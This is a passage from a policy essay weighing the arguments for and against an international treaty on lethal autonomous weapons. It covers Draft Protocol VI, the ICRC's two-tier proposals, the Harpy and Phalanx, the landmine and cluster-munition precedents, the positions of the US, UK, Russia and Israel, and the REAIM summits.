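Supporters argue that machines cannot make the judgements humanitarian law requires of an attacker. Matching sensor readings to a stored pattern can work for a tank, which has a distinctive shape and heat signature. But a wounded soldier beside a rifle may look to a camera much like a sniper lying in wait, and the law protects only the wounded soldier. Proportionality is harder still, because there is no pattern to match. Someone has to decide how much destroying a particular bridge at a particular time is worth, and how many civilian deaths would be too many.

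*Draft Protocol VI* (2022), sponsored by Argentina and ten other states, put part of this argument into draft legal text. It would cover systems that cannot distinguish between civilians, enemy fighters and fighters who are out of action. Seven of its eleven sponsors were Latin American, and the others were Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Kazakhstan and the Philippines. A later version, in 2023, had fourteen sponsors.

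The argument depends partly on the state of the technology. AI models can already detect whether a man in a photograph has his hands up, so it would be unwise to base a permanent ban on the claim that no machine will ever do this reliably in war. Supporters also make a legal argument that does not depend on accuracy. Humanitarian law was "written for humans and not machines", as Docherty and Wareham put it in Just Security, so a person has the duty to judge an attack. On this view, better software gives a commander better information, but the duty remains the commander's.

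The argument about responsibility follows from this. Suppose a commander launches a weapon that has passed all its tests, and it kills a family on a tractor. A criminal court would normally need to show that someone intended the deaths or knew they would happen. The commander expected the weapon to find armoured vehicles. The programmers may have finished their work years earlier in another country, and the manufacturer delivered what the army ordered. It may be impossible to convict any of them, even though a soldier who had knowingly shot the same family would face trial.

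The state whose forces launched the weapon is still responsible for a breach of humanitarian law and may owe compensation, a point that opponents of a treaty rely on. Al-Monitor (2026) paraphrases Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the Geneva talks, as saying that states that want new rules speak of accountability gaps in a body of law that places obligations on states and individuals. Russia and the United States, among others, think existing law is enough. Because the state remains responsible, the gap is narrower than campaigners sometimes suggest. It is mostly in the criminal responsibility of individuals, though that may matter most to the family's surviving relatives.

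A treaty could narrow the gap by imposing duties that apply before a strike. If the law required every weapon to have a working way to abort a strike, an officer who launched one without it would have broken the law whatever happened next. The sponsors of Draft Protocol VI also wanted states to register and track autonomous weapons, so that investigators could trace responsibility through the chain of command and to developers and manufacturers.

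### Dignity

Other supporters object to killing people on the basis of sensor data, even when the target is lawful. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs told the conference in Costa Rica that "human lives must never be reduced to mere data sets" for algorithms to interpret. Stop Killer Robots likewise objected, in its *Statement to the Permanent Council of the Organization of American States*, that "people are processed as objects". These supporters argue that a machine does not understand what a life is, and that a person should not die because a sensor reading crossed a threshold.

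An artillery shell does not recognise its victims as people either, but somebody chose to fire it at that place and time. A weapon that searches for people kills a particular person because its software put them in a category. This difference is real, but it becomes fairly small when a gun crew fires at coordinates from an automatic radar and never sees the target.

The dignity argument rests on a moral conviction, so improvements in accuracy cannot refute it, but it gives people who do not share that conviction little reason to accept a treaty. It also applies mainly to weapons that target people rather than tanks or radars, which is one reason supporters propose to treat the two kinds of weapon differently.

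CARICOM governments linked dignity to discrimination by race, nationality, class, religion, gender and age. Software trained mostly on images of one population may misread people from another, and Draft Protocol VI would bar states from relying on data that perpetuates social bias. In *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023), Amnesty International extends the concern beyond war, warning about growing autonomy in police equipment, including systems that use data to predict crime.

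### Armed groups and the threshold for war

West Africa and the Caribbean have reason to fear the proliferation of autonomous weapons. Guns made legally elsewhere already reach gangs and insurgents there, and a small drone with recognition software could follow the same routes. Unlike a stolen rifle, the drone would let a gang kill a chosen kind of target without anyone nearby for the police to catch.

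A serious weakness in the argument is that gangs do not sign treaties. A treaty can only restrict the states and companies that gangs get their weapons from. That would help against factory-made systems, and Draft Protocol VI requires safeguards against hacking, diversion and acquisition by terrorist groups. It would help much less against a group that buys hobby drones and downloads free image-recognition software. Even so, an armed group might find it harder to build a reliable weapon than to steal one, and the safeguards against diversion would be useful as long as that is true.

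Supporters also argue that autonomous weapons make it easier to start a war. A government considering an attack must weigh how many of its own soldiers may die. If machines do the fighting, that restraint weakens, and a country like Costa Rica cannot restore it by threatening to retaliate with similar weapons. *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, by the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International, warns that the spread of drones and advanced weapons will significantly lower "the threshold for the use of force", and cites Sudan's war among its examples. Soka Gakkai International helped to organise the CARICOM conference.

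However, remotely flown drones and cruise missiles already let a government attack without risking its troops, and the proposed treaty would not restrict them. Autonomy mainly adds scale. A remotely flown drone needs a crew and a radio link, while one team could launch hundreds of autonomous weapons that need neither. If scale is the danger, limits on how many weapons a commander may launch, and how long they may operate, would matter more than whether any one of them is autonomous.

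### The two-tier design

Under the two-tier approach, a treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and allow the others within limits. The draft of the UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution notes the Secretary-General's calls for a binding treaty of this kind. Supporters usually propose two prohibitions.

One proposed rule covers weapons whose behaviour the user cannot adequately predict or control. If a weapon kept learning after launch and changed what it classifies as an enemy vehicle, earlier tests would no longer show what it would attack, so a commander could not judge whether the attack would be lawful.

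The other proposed ban covers weapons that target people. Apart from the argument about dignity, there is a practical reason for it. A tank remains a military object, but a person who is fighting in the morning may be a prisoner by noon, and no sensor can detect that status directly. In an August 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of international humanitarian law, asked states to add a ban on systems "designed or used to target humans directly" to the expert group's draft (ICRC, 2026). The request shows that the draft had no such ban, although CARICOM had asked for one three years earlier.

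For all other autonomous weapons, supporters propose duties. The ICRC set out the usual list in 2021:

- *Type of target.* The weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and air-defence radars. A lorry carrying shells is military only because of how an army is using it, and it may be carrying flour by the time the weapon arrives.
- *Duration and area.* What a commander knows about a place goes out of date. An officer who has just seen that a road is empty can answer for the next twenty minutes, but hardly for the next three days.
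- *Supervision.* People must be able to watch the weapon and to intervene or switch it off in time.
- *Situation.* Some weapons may be acceptable only where there are no civilians, for example at sea.

Some of the proposed treaty rules are less controversial than they may seem. The expert group's 2023 report already listed limits on target types, duration, area and scale among the ways states can comply with existing law. A treaty would make these limits standing obligations, rather than measures states should take when necessary. Prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people would be a much larger step.

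Draft Protocol VI shows what the duties might look like in legal form. States would have to keep meaningful human control over a weapon throughout its life, including by remote deactivation, and prevent lasting environmental damage. They would review new weapons and any modification that changes a weapon's effects, even if the weapon modified itself by learning. They would also report and meet every year, and could add a technical annex to keep the rules up to date. The draft also protects every state's right to use AI peacefully, which matters to countries that fear rich states will use security rules to keep technology from them.

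The main prohibition in the draft has a flaw. It bans a weapon if its autonomous functions are for attacks outside meaningful human control "and" its use does not comply with humanitarian law or the public conscience. Read literally, this requires both conditions, so a weapon that nobody controlled would be lawful as long as its use met those standards. A government that wanted such weapons would notice this, even though the sponsors probably did not intend it.

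| Proposal | Ban on uncontrolled weapons | Ban on targeting people | Duties for other autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Protocol VI, 2022 | Yes, but perhaps only if their use is also unlawful | No separate ban | Human control, deactivation, reviews, registers, annual reports |
| CARICOM declaration, 2023 | Yes, for unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons | Yes | Regulations |
| ICRC proposals, 2021 and 2026 | Yes, for unpredictable weapons | Yes | Limits on target, time, area and situation; supervision |

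### How the rules would treat the Harpy

The Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting aircraft, is a good test of the treaty's scope because it is a real weapon and far from the most advanced. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The Harpy does all three, so the treaty would cover it.

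The radar-seeking weapon would probably escape both prohibitions. Its makers and users set the radar signals it will look for before they launch it, so a commander knows what kind of target it will attack, though not exactly which one or when. Its explosion may kill the radar's crew, but its target is the radar, and the ICRC's proposed ban concerns weapons that target humans directly.

The Harpy would therefore be legal within limits. An air-defence radar would pass the ICRC's test for targets because it is military by nature. A civilian airport's radar borrowed by an air force would fail, even if existing law allowed an attack on it. The commander would also have to limit the Harpy to an area and period in which the information about nearby civilians was still accurate.

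The difficulty with the original Harpy is supervision, because it is a fire-and-forget weapon that nobody can recall after launch. Under Draft Protocol VI, meaningful human control includes the ability of operators "to deactivate, terminate, or abort the operation of the weapon altogether". A state that joined the protocol would have to modify its Harpies or give them up. The change is technically possible, since the Harpy's successor, the Harop, has a link through which an operator can watch and call off the attack. But an enemy can try to jam that link, which is one reason armies want weapons that work without it.

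If the radar detector were replaced with a camera and software that looks for people carrying rifles, the weapon might look nearly the same on a runway, but CARICOM and the ICRC would ban it outright, however small the area and however short the flight. Draft Protocol VI is less clear. Its sponsors would ask whether anyone controlled the attack and whether the software could tell a fighter from a farmer with a hunting gun, or from a fighter trying to surrender.

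### Why voluntary principles do not satisfy treaty supporters

On 16 February 2023, a week before governments met at Belén, the United States proposed a political declaration on military AI and the Netherlands published the first REAIM call to action. Both were voluntary alternatives to a binding treaty. In Just Security, Docherty and Wareham compare them with the text from Belén and find them much weaker. Both voluntary texts accept that states will keep developing and acquiring autonomous weapons, provided they follow existing law, processes and ethical principles. The REAIM text also warns that armies that adopt AI too late may be at a military disadvantage.

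Docherty and Wareham object partly to the content of the voluntary texts. Such a text could ban targeting people, but the two from 2023 did not. They also suspect that these texts let governments appear to be "doing something" while resisting new law, and that the texts may encourage more investment in the weapons. They offer no direct evidence of this effect on investment, which would be hard to separate from the effect of the wars that have made drones attractive.

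The better reason for a binding treaty is that it obliges each country to enforce the rules at home. Draft Protocol VI requires members to take "legislative and other measures" to prevent and suppress violations by anyone under their jurisdiction. Parliaments would have to pass laws, after which prosecutors could charge traffickers and customs officers could seize shipments. A voluntary call creates no such obligations, and a later minister can abandon it without telling anyone. CARICOM and ECOWAS governments worried about diversion would gain more from a transfer ban that courts can enforce than from a military's promise to use AI responsibly.

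The draft treaty would be binding, but it has no inspectors. Members would send in reports and "consult and cooperate" when they had a problem. Inspection would be hard anyway, because a software update could turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one overnight, and the wreckage might not show whether a person approved the strike. Supporters don't have a full answer to this objection. They can point to registers and to records kept inside the weapon, but an army would have to hand those over.

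### The landmine and cluster-munition precedents

Supporters cite two earlier treaties as evidence that they need not wait for the main military powers. In 1996, CCW members agreed to only modest new limits on landmines. That October, Canada invited governments to return and sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which they did in December 1997. In February 2007, Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after CCW members had again failed to agree to negotiate a ban. Governments adopted the resulting treaty in May 2008. Docherty and Wareham conclude that like-minded states that make decisions by vote can negotiate a strong treaty in "15 months or less", either independently or through the General Assembly.

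The United States, Russia and China joined neither the anti-personnel mine treaty nor the cluster-munition treaty. Members nevertheless destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled anti-personnel mines, and the cluster-munition ban had some effect in the United States. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, and mentioned the difficulty of getting approval for sales. When critics call a ban without the producers empty, supporters usually reply that the treaty makes the weapon disreputable, and that buyers, banks and allies begin to avoid it.

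More recent events have weakened that reply. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. In 2025 Lithuania left the cluster-munition treaty, and Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland began withdrawing from the landmine treaty. The five governments said they needed mines because of the threat from Russia, which had never accepted the ban and had laid mines across Ukraine. A ban that holds in peacetime may therefore fail when a member feels threatened by a neighbour that has not joined it.

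A treaty on autonomous weapons is also harder to secure than the landmine ban was. By 1997 landmines had been killing and maiming civilians for decades, and campaigners could bring survivors to meetings. Armies thought mines useful but rarely decisive, whereas many now expect autonomy to decide future wars. Autonomy is also harder to recognise than a mine, because it may be only a setting in a drone's software.

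The landmine treaty offers some encouragement on this last point. It bans mines that a victim sets off by stepping on them or coming near. A Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, is legal if a soldier watching the road fires it and illegal if a tripwire does. Governments therefore have experience with a ban that depends on who triggers a weapon rather than on what the weapon is. Armies can break this rule in a few seconds with a piece of wire, but most of the treaty's members have kept it.

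The cluster-munition treaty is a more awkward precedent. It exempts munitions that carry fewer than ten heavy bomblets, if each bomblet can detect and attack a single object and can destroy or deactivate itself. In 2008, therefore, governments regarded a sensor that finds its own target as a safeguard for civilians. That fits the lower tier of a two-tier treaty, which would allow a carefully limited weapon to attack vehicles, but it does not support the claim that autonomy is always a danger.

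A third precedent for supporters is the CCW's own ban on blinding laser weapons. Governments adopted it in 1995, before armies had used such lasers on any scale, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. It shows that states can ban a weapon early and by consensus. However, they gave up little, because few generals thought they needed weapons that blind people permanently.

### What a ban would be worth without the main producers

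The value of such a treaty to a country like Sierra Leone depends on which danger its government is worried about. If every West African state joined but the United States, Russia, China and Israel did not, the treaty would give Sierra Leone very little protection against a major power. A Russian or American force in the region would be as free to use autonomous weapons as before, and Sierra Leone could only condemn it.

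Even without the main producers, a treaty would help limit the spread of autonomous weapons within the region. No member could legally buy banned systems, sell them or let them pass through its ports, and a neighbour that secretly acquired some would be breaking the law. But a producer outside the treaty could still supply an armed group directly. The Freetown delegates wrote mainly about traffickers, armed groups and a regional arms race, so their case for a treaty depends less on the main producers joining than the argument about strong states attacking weak ones does.

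A treaty without the producers could also be stricter. Under the CCW's consensus rule, supporters have had to work with a text that lacks the ban on targeting people. Even so, Automated Decision Research counted 76 states ready to negotiate on that text by September 2026, and the ICRC and the Secretary-General called the group's work "an ideal basis" for negotiations. In the working paper, the ICRC urged states to keep the existing elements as a baseline and not to weaken the definition. These supporters evidently thought it was worth first trying a more modest text with the producers taking part.

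Supporters of a treaty have not yet won a promise of binding rules. In November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). If supporters follow the example of the landmine treaty, they could probably get both prohibitions into a treaty fairly quickly. But that treaty would not, at least at first, bind the armies most able to build these weapons, and supporters would have to rely on public disapproval to influence governments that have so far resisted such pressure.

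## The case against a new treaty, and the voluntary alternative

Few states openly oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but they include some of the states most able to build such weapons. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, counts about a dozen opponents, including the United States, Israel and Russia (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The positions of other important states are less clear. In 2024, the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* listed those three, China, India, Japan and the United Kingdom as either opposed or undecided.

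The United States, Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom set out their reasons that year in submissions to the UN Secretary-General. All four think that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and want to keep the subject in the CCW, where any of them can block a decision. Their other reasons differ and sometimes contradict one another.

### Whether existing law is enough

The United States holds that the law imposes duties on people and armies, not on machines. On this view, the commander must judge proportionality before launching a weapon, so nobody needs to show that the weapon can judge it. The test is whether the commander may reasonably rely on the weapon. In 2023 the United States and six allies (Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea) wrote this into draft articles. Under these, a commander who relies on an autonomous function must do so in good faith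 and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is.

If an army has tested a vehicle-hunting weapon only on empty desert roads, a commander would have trouble showing due diligence when sending it over a market town. The commander might have a better case for using it against tanks that are already shelling a hospital, since people would also die if the army waited. The due diligence standard is flexible, which suits armies, but it is hard to know in advance whether a given attack would meet it.

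The draft articles have two tiers, like most treaty proposals. The upper tier would ban weapons designed to target civilians, to always cause excessive harm, or to carry out attacks for which commanders would not be responsible. Humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians and excessive harm, so an army that obeys the law would give up very little. The Americans wanted the expert group to clarify how the law applies, then look for gaps, and only then consider new rules. That order is sensible, but they set no deadline, and diplomats had already spent ten years discussing the subject in Geneva.

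Israel takes a harder line and considers existing law sufficient for "any future use" of these weapons in armed conflict. Its lawyers distinguish the rules of humanitarian law, such as the ban on attacking civilians, from practical matters that may help an attacker obey them, such as human control, predictability and reliability. Israel says that no requirement in international law refers to human control over weapons. It also objects to judging a weapon by its capabilities alone, because the same weapon may be lawful at sea and unlawful in a city.

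This is probably an accurate account of the law's wording, though Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC think the existing rules imply human control. It is a weaker argument against a treaty, because the absence of a rule today is why treaty supporters want to negotiate one.

The Russian Federation sees no "convincing reasons" to limit autonomous weapons immediately or adapt the law to them, and thinks it premature even to negotiate "rules of behaviour". It argues that appeals to humanity and the public conscience are not enough to justify banning a weapon. It also considers legal reviews of new weapons a national matter and holds that states need not publish anything about them.

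Russia accepts that human control is an important restraint, as long as each state chooses its form. It lists limits on target types, duration, area and scale, as well as timely deactivation. These are close to the limits the ICRC wants in a treaty. Russia and the ICRC therefore agree on much of what a careful army would do, but disagree about whether anyone else may require a state to do it.

In its *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Britain says there is "no gap" in the law, which it describes as flexible enough for any technology. But Britain, unlike the other three, says that people must be involved enough to have "meaningful human control". The United States avoids that phrase in its own policies, and gives a good reason. An operator might control every part of a weapon and still approve each strike by reflex, with little judgement.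 Conversely, the US Air Force has a system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground, which reduces the pilot's control but does what the pilot wants.

Britain also relies on a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The United States and Israel never joined that protocol. They accept many of the same rules as customary law, but "existing law" still differs slightly among the four governments.

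### Defensive weapons and precision

Many warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles. A missile flying just above the water at about the speed of sound covers ten kilometres in roughly thirty seconds, and the gun can engage it only near the end of that flight. If a sailor had to confirm every shot, some missiles would get through. In automatic mode, the Phalanx, the navy's Aegis system and the Patriot air-defence system all select and attack targets without further human action. The United States says armies have used such weapons for decades without controversy, and warns against rules that would treat them as a new danger.

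The warning is a strong argument against a broad ban on autonomous weapons, but a much weaker one against the two-tier treaty that most supporters now want. The Phalanx would meet nearly all of the conditions the ICRC has proposed, because it attacks objects that are military by nature, operates close to the ship and is supervised by a crew that can switch it off. Opponents could still reply that a treaty would put these systems in a category that later meetings might restrict further. Russia makes a similar point when it objects to singling out existing "highly automated" weapons.

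The Americans also argue that autonomy can save civilians. They fear that restrictions would hold back new "smart" weapons and leave armies using "dumb" ones. Software that combines several sensors may identify a target more accurately than a tired soldier does. It may also let a weapon strike a particular part of a vehicle, so a smaller explosion is enough. A commander who risks a machine rather than a crew can wait longer and gather more information before firing.

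Russia agrees that these weapons can reduce mistakes, but it counts an operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" among the sources of human error, along with mental and physical state. A soldier's conscience can make him disobey an order, but that order may be unlawful. Those who object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity would count such moral hesitation as one of the main reasons to keep a person involved.

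Whether autonomous weapons would spare civilians depends largely on what they replace. A guided weapon that recognises a rocket launcher is likely to kill fewer bystanders than a barrage of unguided shells aimed at the same field, but it may be no better than a remotely flown drone whose crew can watch the launcher for an hour. If the weapon is cheap, an army may also attack targets it would otherwise have left alone, so total harm could rise even as each strike becomes more accurate. The American submission gives examples of how autonomy could help, but no casualty figures from combat. Its argument supports allowing accurate weapons under conditions, as the lower tier of a treaty would, but less clearly supports rejecting the treaty.

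The United States thinks it is premature to conclude that autonomous weapons make war more likely. It argues that a government faces less pressure to retaliate when it loses an unmanned machine than when it loses a crew. An incident in June 2019 gives this some support. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But that drone was flown remotely and was not autonomous, and an adversary that expects less retaliation may be more willing to shoot down unmanned aircraft.

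### Britain's refusal to adopt a definition

In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems urged the British government to define autonomous weapons, arguing that without a definition Britain could hardly make policy or take a full part in international talks. The committee proposed calling a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it could identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator, and "partially" autonomous if it had some autonomy in functions such as identification or interception.

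In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (February 2024), UK ministers refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. They saw a "strong tendency" in the debate to treat any such definition as the starting point for a new legal instrument banning certain systems. This, they wrote, was "a threat to UK Defence interests, and at the worst possible time", given Russia's war in Ukraine and the growing hostility of other possible enemies. They did not accuse the Lords committee of wanting a ban.

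Ministers also objected on technical grounds to the committee's definition, which depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of the limits an army places on it. A drone might contain software that can choose and attack targets, but its owners may have locked it so that an operator must approve every strike. Ministers feared that a ban could still cover such a drone because of its "underlying system potential". Treaty drafters could avoid this by covering only weapons that an army actually uses in autonomous mode, but the treaty would then be harder to check, since a legal drone and a banned one would differ only in a software setting.

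The American experience suggests that the political fear of adopting a definition was exaggerated. The Pentagon has had one since 2012, broad enough to include the Phalanx, and it has not obliged the United States to accept a ban. American diplomats even came to think that states were talking past one another because they had not agreed on which weapons they were discussing. But the British were right about how treaty supporters would use an agreed definition. The 76 states ready to negotiate on the expert group's draft would start from a text that contains one.

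In its submission to the UN, Britain defined "fully autonomous" weapons as those that operate without "context appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility and accountability. It said that it had no such weapons and did not intend to develop them. Since Britain also holds that responsibility can never pass to a machine, it is hard to think of a weapon that would meet its definition. The various definitions give very different results when applied to two real weapons.

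| Definition | Phalanx, in automatic mode | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| United States: once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Covered | Covered |
| Lords committee, "fully" autonomous: can also identify targets, and uses lethal force | Probably covered | Covered |
| Russia: fully autonomous, unmanned, "other than ordnance", with no operator involved | Probably not, because a crew supervises it | Probably not, because it is itself a munition |
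| Britain, "fully autonomous": no context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility | Not covered | Not covered if a commander sets suitable limits |

Differing definitions explain an apparent contradiction among the treaty's opponents. In February 2025 the Russian Federation (2025) told other members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe that no working models of lethal autonomous weapons existed. The United States had said the year before that armies had been using autonomous weapons for decades. Both statements can be true, because Russia's definition leaves out most of what the American one includes. Both countries can therefore argue against regulation, Russia on the grounds that it is too early and the United States on the grounds that the weapons are too familiar to need it.

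British policy on a treaty seems not to have changed after the new government took office in July 2024. In October 2026 an Irish-led group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a mandate to negotiate. Britain did not back the call, according to a Guardian report summarised in a blog post, Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Britain has shifted somewhat on definitions. Its diplomats have joined the argument in Geneva over the wording of a shared definition, and it did not block the text that the talks agreed in September 2026, although the consensus rule would have allowed it to. Allowing an international text is still a smaller step than adopting a definition for its own forces.

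### The 2023 dispute over reliability and traceability

The clearest case of governments accepting something as policy but resisting it as law arose in the expert group in May 2023. In a draft passage, the group's Brazilian chair, Flávio Soares Damico, asked states to ensure that an autonomous weapon was sufficiently "predictable, reliable, understandable and explainable, and traceable". A reliable weapon performs as expected from its tests, and a traceable one leaves enough of a record for investigators to work out afterwards why it attacked what it did.

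The Pentagon had already adopted such principles for military AI, including reliability and traceability, in 2020, and Britain had published its own in 2022. Yet Boulanin found that the states with such principles at home, notably the United States and Britain, pushed back most. They argued that the principles did not come from humanitarian law and so did not belong in the text. Russia and Israel wanted to delete them for the same reason.

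Austria and Mexico answered that nobody should use existing law as a reason to refuse new requirements, since the CCW exists to develop that law. Their reply is strong because the CCW's ban on blinding lasers went beyond older rules, and if treaties could include only requirements already in law, states could never agree on new ones.

A cautious lawyer might reasonably accept the word "explainable" in a policy and refuse it in a treaty, so the American and British position was not simply hypocritical. A defence ministry interprets its own principles, can grant exceptions and can rewrite them when the technology changes. Under a treaty, foreign governments and perhaps judges would have a say in what the word means, and engineers don't agree on how far anyone can explain the output of a large neural network. Treaty supporters want the principles in law because a ministry that can rewrite them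 can also drop them.

Most of the passage on accountability was also cut. The chair had proposed a responsible chain of command, designs that allow investigators to attribute responsibility, training for users, and procedures for reporting and investigating incidents, but only the reference to training survived. Russia was among the states that objected, arguing that these were matters for each state to decide and needed no common standard. In 2024, the United States argued that autonomous weapons could improve accountability because they can automatically log what they do. That is plausible, but the logs would help victims' families only if the army had to keep and disclose them.

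### Rivals who would break the rules

In their reply to the Lords, British ministers also made the argument that probably matters most to defence ministries. They wrote that adversaries would use "international pressure and legal instruments" to constrain legitimate research while pursuing unsafe uses themselves. On this view, a treaty would restrain Britain but not its enemies. By November 2026 the Americans were making the same case. Developpez.com's *Les USA vont s'opposer à l'adoption d'un traité international juridiquement contraignant* (2026) reports that the US delegation opposed a binding treaty because it would leave the field open to adversaries who ignored it.

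This fear is more serious because a drone's software is hard to inspect. A government that cheated might gain a large advantage in the first week of a war, and others might be unable to prove the breach until afterwards, if ever. The four governments said little about verification in their 2024 submissions, perhaps because the same objection applies to much of the law they defend. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether an officer properly weighed civilian harm before an air strike, yet no government concludes that the rule of proportionality is useless.

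Britain has also accepted one-sided restraint before, by joining the bans on landmines and cluster munitions without Russia. The expected military disadvantage is greater now, because a force that has to keep a radio link to each drone may lose to one that doesn't once jamming starts. The argument against one-sided restraint is therefore strongest when applied to a general ban on autonomy. It is rather weak against a ban on weapons that nobody can predict or control, since a responsible commander would not want them even if the enemy had them.

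Britain calls the consensus rule "crucial" because all countries developing these weapons, or likely to, would have to negotiate any new rules and be bound by them. The reasoning is fair, but in practice relying on consensus lets Russia decide whether Britain accepts new law. Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" at the CCW's conference in November 2026 (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

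### The American declaration and the REAIM summits

Opponents of a treaty have supported some international commitments. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by May 2024. It covers all military AI, from weapons to logistics, and contains ten measures. For example, endorsing states should build systems with methods and data that their own defence staff can audit, and test those systems rigorously throughout their working life. The systems should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

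Three months after proposing that last safeguard, the United States objected in Geneva to a similar requirement for autonomous weapons. As with reliability, it would recommend the practice but not accept it as a standard for judging whether an attack was lawful.

The REAIM summits, which began in the same month, have each produced a voluntary text of similar breadth.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
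|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 of 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 on the day; 45 on a later list | No | No |

The figure of 35 comes from a Reuters report, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026). More governments joined afterwards. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from the Singapore research school RSIS, counted 40 three weeks later, and the Spanish foreign ministry's web page for REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. Even 45 is well below the total for Seoul.

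The 35 states affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing and training. They also agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", so a state could keep its procedures secret without breaking this commitment.

The texts have changed from summit to summit. In Seoul the endorsing states called for human involvement in decisions about using nuclear weapons, which was the main reason China did not endorse the text, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The A Coruña text omits the subject. RSIS points out that an expert commission set up for REAIM had recommended a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts. States adopted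 none of these proposals.

Support may have fallen partly because the organisers asked for more. The Seoul text gave little detail on how to carry out its principles, and the organisers wanted the next one to do so. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even without legal force. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits, but each fears restraining itself while its adversaries do not. A voluntary text was supposed to make that choice easier, since a state can abandon it at any time. Governments that still hesitate are probably worried about more than the legal form of a commitment.

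The Spanish list includes few of the Latin American and African states that have asked for a treaty. It has Chile, Ecuador, Panama, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal, but not Brazil, Costa Rica, Mexico, Nigeria, Sierra Leone or South Africa. Some of the governments missing from the list may not have attended. Austria and the Philippines, both firm supporters of a treaty, endorsed the text, so at least some governments see voluntary principles as a step towards binding rules or a useful addition to them.

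### Whether voluntary commitments change conduct

The United States is the best test so far of the voluntary framework, because it wrote much of it and has published detailed rules for its own forces. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, senior officials must approve most new systems before formal development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. Engineers must test the weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. These are serious requirements, and they probably affect which weapons the Pentagon buys. But the directive dates from 2012, about ten years before the Political Declaration, so the declaration did not bring it about. The United States was asking other governments to adopt practices it already followed.

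The declaration led to a plenary meeting and several working groups, where officials could compare methods of testing and training. Smaller armed forces that had no policy on military AI may have learned from these meetings. Just Security reports that the process stopped after the US administration changed in 2025. That October the United States voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI, though it had previously supported the Assembly's work on the subject. It objected to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology and American forces, and called UN decisions about the future of AI a violation of national sovereignty.

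The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and accepts "any lawful use" as the limit, a major departure from the ten measures of 2023. No treaty barred the change, and the administration could make it without a vote in Congress or a notice of withdrawal. This doesn't prove that a treaty would have held, since governments also leave treaties, as five countries are doing with the landmine ban. But those countries had to announce their withdrawal and wait six months for it to take effect.

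The American case also weakens the claim that existing law and national policy are together sufficient. In 2023 American diplomats could cite demanding principles at home when they argued that negotiators in Geneva did not need to codify them. In 2026 they would have had less to cite. The voluntary track has meanwhile lost its most powerful sponsor, and the A Coruña summit ended with no indication of a fourth summit.

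## Why the summits left weapons out: the organisers' reasons and the critics' answer

In their introductory paper for the Bletchley summit, British officials explained why they were leaving bias, disinformation and job losses mostly to other forums, but gave no reason for leaving out military use. The explanations come mainly from other people, including a former security official who attended, an opposition MP who predicted the omission, think-tank analysts and campaigners. Two of the organisers also explained much about how they chose the summit's subject when they answered MPs' questions a week later.

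### The case for a summit without weapons

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, makes the best argument for keeping the subjects apart. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he describes the dangers of AI as "largely separate challenges". Managing disruption in the labour market, tackling disinformation and keeping military AI under human control have little in common. On this view, AI safety is not a single subject that one summit can deal with. An engineer who can test whether a chatbot gives useful advice on growing a pathogen has no special knowledge of when an officer may launch a weapon.

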